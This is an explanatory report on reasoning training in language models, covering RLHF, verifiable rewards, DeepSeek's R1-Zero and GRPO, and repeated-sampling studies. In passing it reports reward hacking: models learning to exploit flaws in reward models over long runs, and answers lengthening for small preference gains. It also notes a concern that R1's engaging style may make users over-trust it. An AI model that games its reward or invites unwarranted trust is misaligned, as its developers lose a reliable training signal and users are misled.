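# How reasoning training changed the behaviour of language models after 2023

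## How 2023 models were trained and what reasoning training adds

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, predicting each piece from the text so far. The models the public came to know in 2023, most prominently OpenAI's GPT-4, mostly answered questions without writing out their reasoning first. In September 2024 OpenAI released a model that wrote out a long stretch of reasoning before answering, and by late 2026 the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did so by default.

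The change came from a new stage of training called *reasoning training*. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program makes many attempts, a rule scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Reasoning training rewards a language model for correct final answers after it has written out its reasoning. Developers often combine it with examples of reasoning for the model to imitate. A *reasoning model* has had this training and normally writes reasoning before it answers. In this report, a *2023 model* is a model of the GPT-4 generation, which had no reinforcement learning on long reasoning.

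### Text prediction, example answers and human ratings

A language model handles text as tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. An English token averages about three quarters of a word. In the first and most expensive stage, pretraining, the developer feeds the model an enormous body of web pages, books and program code. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. It minimises the sum, over all positions, of −log p(next token | earlier tokens). Predicting the next token of a chemistry textbook well requires some knowledge of chemistry, so the model learns a great deal this way.

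Researchers call a model that has only been pretrained a *base model*. It has no particular tendency to be helpful. Given an exam question, it may well write another question instead of answering, because exam papers continue that way.

Instruction tuning teaches the model the missing format, a request followed by an answer. People write requests with good answers, and the developer trains the model to predict those answers. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the stages that follow pretraining, developers normally make one or two passes through the examples.

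Good answers are slow to write and much quicker to judge, so the last stage relies on ratings. The model produces two answers to one request, A and B, and a person marks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, to give every answer a score r. The scores should predict the raters' choices, with the chance that a person prefers A to B equal to 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Lambert illustrates the difficulty of scoring with a request to explain opportunity cost, where no single reply is correct and one score has to represent clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness. The score can also reward qualities nobody wanted. In early systems, answers grew longer for marginal gains in the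 preference rankings.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 confirmed that the model was trained in this general way, first to predict text and then on human feedback. OpenAI withheld the model's size, its training data and the amount of computation used to train it.

### Why writing out the steps helps

A model produces each token by passing the text so far through a fixed stack of layers. This takes roughly two arithmetic operations for each parameter in use, plus an amount that grows with the length of the text. The amount of computation does not depend on the difficulty of the question, so a model that answers immediately uses about as much to produce the first token of its answer to a hard question as to an easy one.

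Lambert uses the example of adding all the prime numbers less than 20. A model that replies immediately has to find eight primes and add them up in the one pass through its layers that produces the answer. A model that writes "2 + 3 = 5, then 5 + 5 = 10" and so on has only one small addition to do at each step, because it can read the previous sum in the text it has already written. After seven additions it arrives at 77. Fifty tokens of working give the model about fifty passes in sequence instead of one.

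Users of earlier models had to prompt them to write out their reasoning. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google put a few worked solutions before the question, a technique they called chain-of-thought prompting, and found that large models copied the format and solved more problems. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found the same year that adding one sentence, "Let's think step by step", gave much of the same improvement. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, it raised the accuracy of one OpenAI model from 10.4% to 40.7%. The model's parameters were the same in both conditions, so the whole gain came from the text it wrote before the answer.

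That text is the model's *written reasoning*, and the computation a model uses while answering is *test-time compute*. One way to use more of it is to reason at greater length. Another is to generate many answers to the same question and pick one, such as the most frequent. Researchers had studied both methods before any reasoning model existed. The 2023 models could reason in writing, and users knew that it helped, but the models had not been trained at large scale to make that writing end in a correct answer.

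### A reward for the right answer

Reasoning training can replace the reward model with a simple scoring rule. For the sum of primes, Lambert explains, a short piece of code extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with 77. The response earns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For programming, the rule runs the model's code against tests. A Fibonacci function, for example, has to return 0 for input 0, 1 for input 1 and 55 for input 10. It earns 1 only if it passes every test, though some developers give partial credit. This kind of score is called a *verifiable reward*. The term also covers tasks without a single known answer, since many different programs can pass the same tests.

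In each training loop, the model writes several answers to each of many questions, the rule marks them, and training shifts the model towards the correct ones. The loop then repeats with the same questions. Lambert describes hundreds or even thousands of passes over the data in some cases.

In its simplest form, the rule scores only the final answer, so the reasoning before it gets no credit for being tidy, brief or persuasive. Training makes any writing habit that tends to precede correct answers more common, whether or not a person would have thought to demonstrate it. The reasoning can grow longer in the same way. In this sense, a reasoning model learns for itself when and how to reason. Lambert contrasts this with the wordiness of earlier systems trained on ratings, noting that under reasoning training, longer responses correlate strongly with better performance.

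In one sample from *Thinking*, Google Cloud's guide for developers, a Gemini model solves x² + 4x + 4 = 0 by factoring and finds x = −2. According to the summary of its reasoning, it then confirms the result with the quadratic formula, by completing the square, and by substituting −2 into the equation. In another sample on the same equation, the reasoning used 886 of the 1,525 total tokens.

These habits also appear in tasks that no rule could grade. Lambert compares how two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek respond to the request "Write me a short poem about a goldfish". V3, the ordinary model, replies with eight lines of verse. R1, the reasoning model, first writes out images of bowls and sunlight, possible verbs for the fish's movement and a reminder to be concise, and then produces a poem of fourteen lines.

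The components of reasoning training all existed before 2024. Methods such as STaR, from 2022, had already used correct answers as a training signal for written reasoning. Lambert says these methods led to nothing comparable because they either did not scale to the same level or improved mathematics and coding while weakening the model's other abilities. He also reports that several sources suggest reasoning training became viable only with the leading models of about 2024 onwards. If so, reasoning training depends on what the model learned in pretraining, since it can only reinforce correct answers that the model sometimes reaches.

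A developer can also skip most of the reinforcement learning and train a model to imitate the written reasoning of another model that was trained that way. This is called distillation, and many smaller reasoning models got their abilities from it.

### From o1-preview to the models of late 2026

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and the full o1 that December. It hid the models' written reasoning from users. In the company's own tests, each doubling of the computation spent on thinking raised accuracy by about the same amount. DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, which performed about as well as o1, and published the model's parameters for anyone to download, so outside researchers could now study a strong reasoning model directly. The rest of the industry followed quickly, and Lambert lists 26 notable reports on reasoning models and their training from 2025 alone.

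During that year the amount of reasoning became a setting, and some models could answer with or without reasoning first. The companies call written reasoning "thinking", and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a thinking budget for the Gemini 2.5 models, counted in tokens. On Gemini 2.5 Flash the budget ran from 0, which switched thinking off, to 24,576. Thinking could not be switched off on the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Basu Mallick and Schmid (2025) announced a simpler choice of levels for Gemini 3 in *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*. OpenAI's o3 had offered low, medium and high effort. By the time of GPT-5.2, at the end of 2025, the options included "none", which OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* gives as the default.

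In 2026, users lost the option to turn off thinking in the most capable models. GPT-5.6 still accepted the setting "none", according to OpenAI's migration instructions, and AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, Amazon's guide to running Claude on its cloud, lists Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 as models on which users can disable thinking. The table shows the options for their frontier successors in November 2026, based on OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* and Google Cloud's *Berpikir*, the Indonesian edition of its thinking guide.

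| Model | Effort settings | "Off" setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | low to max | No, returns an error |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | five levels, default high | No, returns an error |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | low to high, default medium | No |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | low to xhigh, default high | No |

In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) presents Argon as Google's latest frontier model. Hydrogen, which came out a month later, is faster and cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra dates from 17 November 2026.

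These models have no off switch for reasoning, but how much they reason varies by request. OpenAI puts the range at a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem, and Google Cloud warns developers that some requests may get a reply with no thinking. The setting acts more like a ceiling or a general inclination, and the model determines the actual amount. The setting still has a large effect on cost, because users pay for reasoning tokens as output. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, tested GPT-6.2 Astra at several settings by having it draw a pelican riding a bicycle. The drawing cost 11.55 cents at high effort and 88.71 cents at max.

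In 2022, users added a sentence to their prompts to make the model work through a problem. Anthropic now advises developers to delete lines such as "answer directly without deliberating" from their prompts, because in its tests such lines did not stop Claude Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above.

### Three kinds of comparison

Any given difference between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra could come from something other than reasoning training, because the models also differ in their pretraining data, the tools they can use, the rest of their training and probably their size. The evidence on what reasoning training does comes from three kinds of comparison, some more reliable than others.

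The best evidence comes from comparing one base model before and after reasoning training. Pretraining data, size and design are then identical, so any change in behaviour must come from something that happened after pretraining. Published parameters make such experiments possible, and DeepSeek's own work on V3-Base is the best-known case. The trained model has new parameters, but it also writes far more before answering, which uses more test-time compute. A fair test has to separate these two effects, for example by giving the base model many attempts at each question. If the developer also trained the model on examples of reasoning to imitate, their effect has to be separated too.

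Comparing one model with thinking on and off is nearly as clean, but it measures only what the written reasoning contributes, because both settings use the same parameters, which reasoning training has already shaped. It does not show how the model would have behaved without that training, so a reasoning model with thinking switched off is a poor substitute for a 2023 model. Switching thinking off may also fail to remove all the reasoning. Google Cloud cautions that reasoning-style text may still appear in the answer when the thinking budget is zero, and Google says that the "minimal" level on Gemini 3 models does not guarantee that thinking is off. Outsiders can no longer run this experiment on the leading models of late 2026. They can compare low effort with high, which tests the effect of more reasoning but not the effect of having any at all.

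Both designs produce a *matched pair*, meaning two models, or two settings of one model, that differ mainly in reasoning training or in the use of written reasoning.

Comparing frontier models by release date is the weakest method, although it is the only one that covers the whole period from 2023 to the present. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together and does not divide the gains among them. The models' specifications also differ. At launch, GPT-4 could process 8,192 tokens of text at a time, and its training data mostly ended in September 2021. OpenAI's model page, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a capacity of 1,050,000 tokens and knowledge up to 30 April 2026. If the newer model correctly answers a question about a 2024 event that GPT-4 got wrong, its later training data are enough to explain the difference.

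## One model before and after: DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero

In January 2025 DeepSeek published two reasoning models built on the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. R1 was the finished product, while R1-Zero was closer to an experiment. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from the base model using only reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward, with no example answers to imitate and no human ratings. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the company's own paper, documents the run in detail. R1-Zero and V3-Base make an unusually clean before-and-after comparison because only that stage of training separates them.

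V3-Base has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training it into R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs. At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to roughly $202,000, excluding the cost of pretraining.

### The training loop

To get answers from a base model, DeepSeek placed each question inside a short template describing a conversation in which an assistant first thinks through the user's problem and then gives the answer, with tags around each part. The template contains no advice on how to think, because DeepSeek wanted to see which habits the training would produce unprompted. DeepSeek also left out instruction tuning, because it suspected that a model trained to copy human solutions, which often omit the checking and second thoughts, would explore less.

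Each training step used 32 questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, programming and logic. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, for a total of 512, each up to 32,768 tokens long. It sampled each token from the probabilities it had assigned, so the 16 answers could take different approaches.

Two rules then scored every answer. An accuracy rule gave the verifiable reward for a correct result, and a format rule checked that the reasoning was between its tags. The two scores counted equally. DeepSeek avoided reward models here because it had found that a model learns to exploit their flaws during long training runs. It also tried scoring the individual steps of the reasoning, but steps are hard to define, and it is even harder to judge automatically whether one is correct.

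After scoring the answers, the training program updated the model's parameters and moved on to the next 32 questions. Over the run's 10,400 steps, the model produced about 5.3 million answers but went through the full set of questions only 1.6 times. Lambert describes some other runs that went through their questions hundreds of times.

### How GRPO turns scores into an update

DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. It gives answer *i*, with reward r_i, an *advantage* A_i:

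A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_16)) / std(r_1, …, r_16)

An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, with the difference divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how spread out they are. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers to a question are correct and all 16 follow the format. The format reward adds the same amount to every answer, so it cancels out and leaves four scores of 1 and twelve of 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58.

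Correct answers count for more when they are rare. If a share p of the answers is correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of +√((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). A single correct answer among 16 gets about +3.87, while the 15 wrong ones get about −0.26 each. If all 16 are wrong or all 16 are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about accuracy from that question.

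Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, told Science News in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that V3-Base already guessed well enough for the reward to have correct answers to reinforce. In DeepSeek's early attempts with smaller models, of 7 and 16 billion parameters, the answers grew longer and more repetitive without becoming more accurate.

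Size only partly explains how much a model gains from reinforcement learning, since DeepSeek later got clear gains from a 7-billion-parameter model that specialised in mathematics. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, also found that the gains depend on pretraining. Reinforcement learning raised a small Llama model's average over five mathematics tests from 3.3% to 6.8%. After the model had extra pretraining on mathematical text, the same procedure raised its average from 6.0% to 14.8%.

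The advantages enter a larger formula, which the update tries to maximise:

average over i of [ min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D_KL ]

Here ρ_i is the probability that the updated model would write answer *i*, divided by the probability under the version that wrote it. The clipping removes any benefit from pushing this ratio past a set limit, which keeps single updates moderate. The last term, D_KL, measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy. DeepSeek gave this penalty a small weight, β = 0.001, and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. The penalty therefore slowed the drift but didn't keep the model close to its starting point.

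An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict from a partial answer how good the full answer will be. This is especially hard in long reasoning, where the model may later reverse what it wrote at the start. GRPO uses the group's average score instead of a prediction. In DeepSeek's own comparison on mathematics problems, PPO came close to GRPO after careful tuning, so GRPO's main advantage is that it takes less compute and is simpler to run.

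### Accuracy over 10,400 steps

DeepSeek measured the model's progress with the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students. Over the training run, the model's pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the final figure to 86.7%. Human competitors average 37.8%, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the *Nature* version of the paper.

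The gains came mostly on hard problems. On MATH, a collection of competition problems graded from level 1 to 5, accuracy on the three easiest levels soon reached 90–95% and stayed there. On level 5, accuracy rose from about 55% to about 90%.

The starting figure of 15.6% probably understates what V3-Base had learned, because a base model can fail a test when the prompt format is unfamiliar. Liu and colleagues found an extreme case in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model from Alibaba. It averaged 38.2% on five mathematics tests when given only the questions, and 0.0% when the same questions were put in DeepSeek's template. Reinforcement learning with that template would first have to recover the ability the template had disrupted. The template had a different effect on V3-Base, making it more likely to answer, but the model still had no training in answering questions.

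DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, is a fairer baseline. It was built on the same V3-Base with conventional instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, and it scored 39.2% on the same examination. R1-Zero's lead over it is about 39 percentage points instead of 62, which is still very large for two models with identical pretraining. This comparison doesn't show whether V3-Base could already have found the same solutions in many attempts.

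Memorised answers are another possible explanation, because V3-Base's training data run to July 2024 and the examination took place earlier that year. DeepSeek removed texts that shared a run of ten words with the test questions, but acknowledges that paraphrases could remain. The 2025 examination is a better check because it took place after the training. R1 solved 11.3 of its 15 problems on average and V3 solved 3.3, but DeepSeek does not report a result for R1-Zero. Memorising the 2024 problems cannot explain a gap of that size between R1 and V3.

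### What the reward left out

R1-Zero was good at problems with checkable answers and poor at much else. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English within a single response. V3-Base had learned mostly from text in those two languages. Even after thousands of tokens of reasoning, R1-Zero gave the user only the final answer. The reward did not discourage any of this. For example, an answer earned the same score whether it used one language or two.

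The model also became worse at following instructions. On IF-Eval, which tests explicit requirements such as format or length, the score fell from 58.6% for V3-Base to 46.6% for R1-Zero, while V3 scored 86.1%. R1-Zero also did badly on open-ended requests and on editing code in an existing project.

DeepSeek repaired these faults in R1 through four further stages, and published results for the intermediate models, which it called Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

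1. **Examples to imitate.** R1-Zero wrote solutions to thousands of problems, and DeepSeek kept the ones that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote more in the same manner, and people checked the results. Training V3-Base on this collection produced Dev1.
2. **Reinforcement learning on reasoning.** This stage repeated the R1-Zero recipe with an extra reward for language consistency, equal to the share of words in the intended language. It produced Dev2.
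3. **A larger set of examples.** DeepSeek collected about 600,000 correct reasoning examples and 200,000 others, including writing, factual questions and translation. It trained V3-Base on them to get Dev3.
4. **Reinforcement learning on everything.** The last stage combined rule-based rewards for reasoning with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek used the preference scores only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led the model to exploit them. The result was R1.

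The scores, in per cent, show which stage repaired what.

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (competition programming) | 36.2 | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 49.6 | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
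| IF-Eval (explicit instructions) | 86.1 | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 70.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

Most of the mathematical ability was already there in R1-Zero, and the later stages that produced R1 mainly made the model usable. Training on the first set of examples lowered the AIME score by almost 19 points, but the next stage recovered most of that loss. R1 still scored lower than R1-Zero on graduate-level science, and on a Chinese high-school olympiad it scored 78.8% against R1-Zero's 88.1%. In a separate test on a smaller model, the language reward kept the reasoning in one language and left mathematics scores about the same, but slightly lowered coding scores.

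R1's conversational manner came largely from its first-stage training examples. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. For R1, DeepSeek chose examples written as "I" because users find them more engaging. Guo and colleagues caution that this vivid style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that it mainly reflects DeepSeek's choices. R1-Zero is therefore better than R1 for studying what the reward alone produces.

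### Why the answers grew longer

R1-Zero's responses lengthened throughout training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although no rule rewarded length. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the response limit to 65,536 tokens, and response length and accuracy jumped. Apparently the old limit had been cutting off some responses that would have reached correct answers.

DeepSeek attributes the growth in answer length to the model learning to spend more computation on hard problems. Liu and colleagues propose that part of it comes from a flaw in GRPO. In the version they analyse, which DeepSeek published in 2024, the update averages over the tokens of each answer, so it divides the answer's advantage by its length. Take two wrong answers with an advantage of −0.58, one of 1,000 tokens and the other of 10,000. Each token of the short answer receives a push of −0.00058, ten times the −0.000058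 that each token of the long one receives. Training therefore favours longer answers among the wrong ones. Among correct answers, the same division favours shorter ones, because each of their tokens receives a larger share of the reward.

Dividing by the standard deviation introduces a second bias. The spread of rewards is smallest when nearly all the answers to a question are right or nearly all are wrong, so very easy and very hard questions get extra weight. The division multiplies the raw differences by about 4.1 when 1 answer in 16 is correct, but only by 2 when 8 are.

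Their correction, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisions. The advantage becomes the reward minus the group average, so in the earlier example the correct answers get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Where the calculation still needs a divisor, it uses a constant such as the maximum permitted length. Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. With both, responses at first grew longer as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward began to level off. Under Dr. GRPO they grew less, the wrong answers were substantially shorter, and accuracy did not fall. The researchers also found the same division by length in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, even though PPO's own formula does not contain it.

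It is less certain how much of this applies to R1-Zero. The formula in the R1 paper treats each answer as a whole and, taken literally, does not divide by length. Liu and colleagues also measured the two DeepSeek models' answers to 500 MATH problems. From V3-Base to R1-Zero, the average length of correct answers rose from 621 to 4,965 characters and that of wrong answers from 1,039 to 8,206, about eightfold in both cases. The bias should have made wrong answers grow faster, although the comparison is imperfect because the questions R1-Zero still got wrong were presumably harder. The bias also pushes correct answers to be shorter, so it cannot directly explain why they grew so much. A general habit of writing at length could have spread from wrong answers to correct ones. More probably, longer reasoning did help R1-Zero and any bias in the algorithm added to the growth, so length alone is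 poor evidence that a model has learned to reason better.

### The "aha moment"

In the most famous passage from the run, an intermediate version of R1-Zero tries to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. Guo and colleagues print part of its answer. The model squares both sides twice and reaches x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. After an omission in the printed text, it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again from the original equation. DeepSeek took such passages as a sign that self-reflection had emerged from the reward alone.

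The example does not show the model correcting a mistake, however. The algebra before the interruption is right, and the second attempt begins with the same squaring step. If something prompted the restart, it is in the omitted part.

DeepSeek also counted ten reflective words during training: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". Their number rose five- to sevenfold, but the answers were also getting longer. If the answers grew about eightfold, as Liu and colleagues' measurements suggest, reflective words may have become no more frequent per line of text. The comparison is rough, since the two teams used different questions, and words such as "but" and "however" are common in any prose.

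The evidence for "wait" is stronger. The word was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Longer answers cannot explain a rise from almost nothing, although the higher length limit at step 8,200 may have contributed to the later spikes. Even then, "wait" was probably a small part of the total, since the *Nature* supplement's chart for all ten words runs to 14,000 and its chart for "wait" runs to 1,400.

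Liu and colleagues tested whether R1-Zero's self-reflection was new by running V3-Base on the 500 MATH problems with DeepSeek's template. They searched the answers for phrases such as "double-check" and "re-evaluate", had another model judge the same answers, and counted an answer as reflective only when both methods agreed. They left "wait" off their list because it produced too many false positives. V3-Base already reflected on a fair number of the problems, and one of its answers contains the line "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

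The base model could have picked this up from its training data. DeepSeek says that it did not deliberately add synthetic text, but that the web pages it collected included many answers written by OpenAI's models, along with a lot of mathematics and code. The data end in July 2024, so those answers must predate the release of o1-preview. Even so, V3-Base had been trained on plenty of worked reasoning before the reinforcement learning began.

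Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training histories of many open models. They examined 18 runs that applied reinforcement learning directly to base models that hardly ever used the word. In 17 of them, "wait" remained nearly absent, and none of the other phrases they searched for, such as "hmm" and "let me check", took its place. Accuracy on a set of 500 MATH problems still rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points across the 18 runs. One model, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, went from 10.8% to 91.4% while writing "wait" four times in almost 2.4 million tokens.

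In OLMo-3, whose developers published every stage of its training, use of the word rose before any reinforcement learning. It went from 0.04 to 4.03 uses per 1,000 tokens in a late phase of pretraining whose data included written reasoning. Reinforcement learning then increased it to about 12.7. R1-Zero fits this pattern, since the habit was rare in its base model and common after training.

### Whether the reflection helped

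Training can make a habit common even if the habit isn't useful. Kambhampati points out that the reward credits every token of a correct answer, including tangents and dead ends, and he warns against inferring from it that the model has learned anything about the process of solving problems. This matters less over millions of answers than in any single one, because a word that makes no difference to the outcome should appear about equally often in correct and incorrect answers, so the increases and decreases in its probability roughly cancel. By that argument, the rise of "wait" would be some evidence that it helped. But Kou and colleagues found that a different GRPO recipe, applied to the same OLMo-3 base model, did not make the word more common, so its spread must depend partly on details of the algorithm.

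Liu and colleagues tested whether R1-Zero's answers were more accurate when they contained reflection. For each question on which the model sometimes reflected, they collected 100 answers and compared those with reflection to those without. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. This comparison may understate the value of reflection, because a model is more likely to reconsider when an attempt is already going badly. Liu and colleagues also note that reflection might help during training, by leading the model to try more approaches, even if it adds little afterwards.

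Other studies disagree about its value. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, examined more than a million reasoning traces from small models trained with GRPO. The models changed strategy partway through about 6.3% of the traces. These changes did not become more common with training and usually went with lower accuracy. But the training runs lasted at most 1,000 steps and improved mathematics scores by only 4 to 8 points, so they may have ended long before anything like R1-Zero's later behaviour could appear. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that reflections in eight reasoning models mostly confirm the first answer, while *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning does teach models to change wrong answers and keep right ones.

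V3-Base already reflected, so "emerged" is the wrong word for R1-Zero if it means that reflection was new. DeepSeek's narrower observation, that rewarding correct answers made the model reflect more often without anyone asking it to, is better supported. The run does not show how much of the rise from 15.6% to 77.9% came from reflection, because the model also produced longer working, made better first attempts and got practice at answering questions. To separate these effects, DeepSeek would have to repeat the run with reflection suppressed and measure how much of the gain remained.

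## New ability or more reliable use of old ability: the repeated-sampling experiments

R1-Zero's rise in single-attempt accuracy does not show what its base model, V3-Base, could have done with more tries. Reasoning training mainly made an existing ability more dependable if V3-Base would have found most of the same solutions within a few hundred attempts, but it added a new ability if V3-Base would practically never have found them. Since 2025, several research teams have tested this by sampling hundreds or thousands of answers to each question from a model before and after training. Most teams used models much smaller than V3.

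### What pass@k measures

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a question is correct. If a model solves a question with probability p on each attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The score for a whole test is the average over its questions. For example, on a test with two questions, a base model might solve question A 30% of the time and question B 5% of the time. After training, it might solve A 95% of the time and never solve B.

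| Attempts (k) | Base model, A | Base model, B | Base model, average | Trained model, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% | 17.5% | 47.5% |
| 5 | 83% | 23% | 53% | 50% |
| 64 | almost 100% | 96% | 98% | 50% |

With one attempt, the trained model scores almost three times as high as the base model. With five attempts, the base model is slightly ahead, and with 64 it solves nearly all the problems, while the trained model still solves only half.

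Researchers cannot observe p directly, so they draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k answers picked at random from the n include a correct one. The formula is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct answers out of 16, pass@4 is 1 − 1001/1820, or 45%. Even if 128 answers are all wrong, p could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level.

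### Base models overtake their trained versions

DeepSeek researchers noticed in 2024, while developing GRPO, that training raised pass@1 but not pass@k. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this across many models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). For mathematics, they mainly compared Qwen2.5 base models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) with versions that other researchers had trained using GRPO and a reward for correct answers. The six test sets ranged from school word problems to AIME 2024. They gave both versions of each model the same prompt, without worked examples, and up to 1,024 attempts at each question.

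The trained models led when each model had one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Two stronger trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, led by up to almost 30 points on AIME 2024 at first, but they also lost their leads as k rose. The pattern was the same on programming tests and visual mathematics problems, although the starting models for those tests had already had some instruction tuning or distillation.

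Yue and colleagues also tracked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model through GRPO training on 2,000 olympiad-level questions. The scores are percentages.

| Training step | Training questions, pass@1 | Training questions, pass@256 | New olympiad questions, pass@1 | New olympiad questions, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
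| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

On new olympiad questions, pass@1 nearly tripled and pass@256 fell by about 5 points. Most of the gain came in the first 150 training steps, and most of the loss followed.

The starting models also solved almost every problem that the trained models solved. On AIME 2024, one base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model solved 19 of those. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models and that training only made it more likely to be sampled. Distillation was the exception, as a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to imitate R1's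 written reasoning scored well above its base model at every k.

Two other studies found similar results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 school word problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared six trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with the models they were trained from, using at least 1,024 attempts per question. The trained models solved 93% to 99% of the questions that the original models solved. Questions that only the trained model solved made up at most 2% of all the questions it solved.

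Wu and colleagues also trained one Qwen model in two ways on the same dataset. One version imitated worked solutions and the other learned through DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On Minerva, the DAPO version scored higher than the imitation version with one attempt (40.8% against 36.0%) but lower with 256 attempts (55.2% against 66.9%). The original model scored 63.2% with 256 attempts, so on this test reinforcement learning reduced the share of questions the model could solve in that many attempts, while imitation slightly increased it.

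### Similar gains without the training

If reinforcement learning mostly makes a base model's better answers more frequent, a better way of sampling from the base model should achieve much the same. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with a method called power sampling. The probability a language model assigns to a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Power sampling aims to draw answers in proportion to that probability raised to the fourth power, so an answer twice as probable as another would be drawn sixteen times as often.

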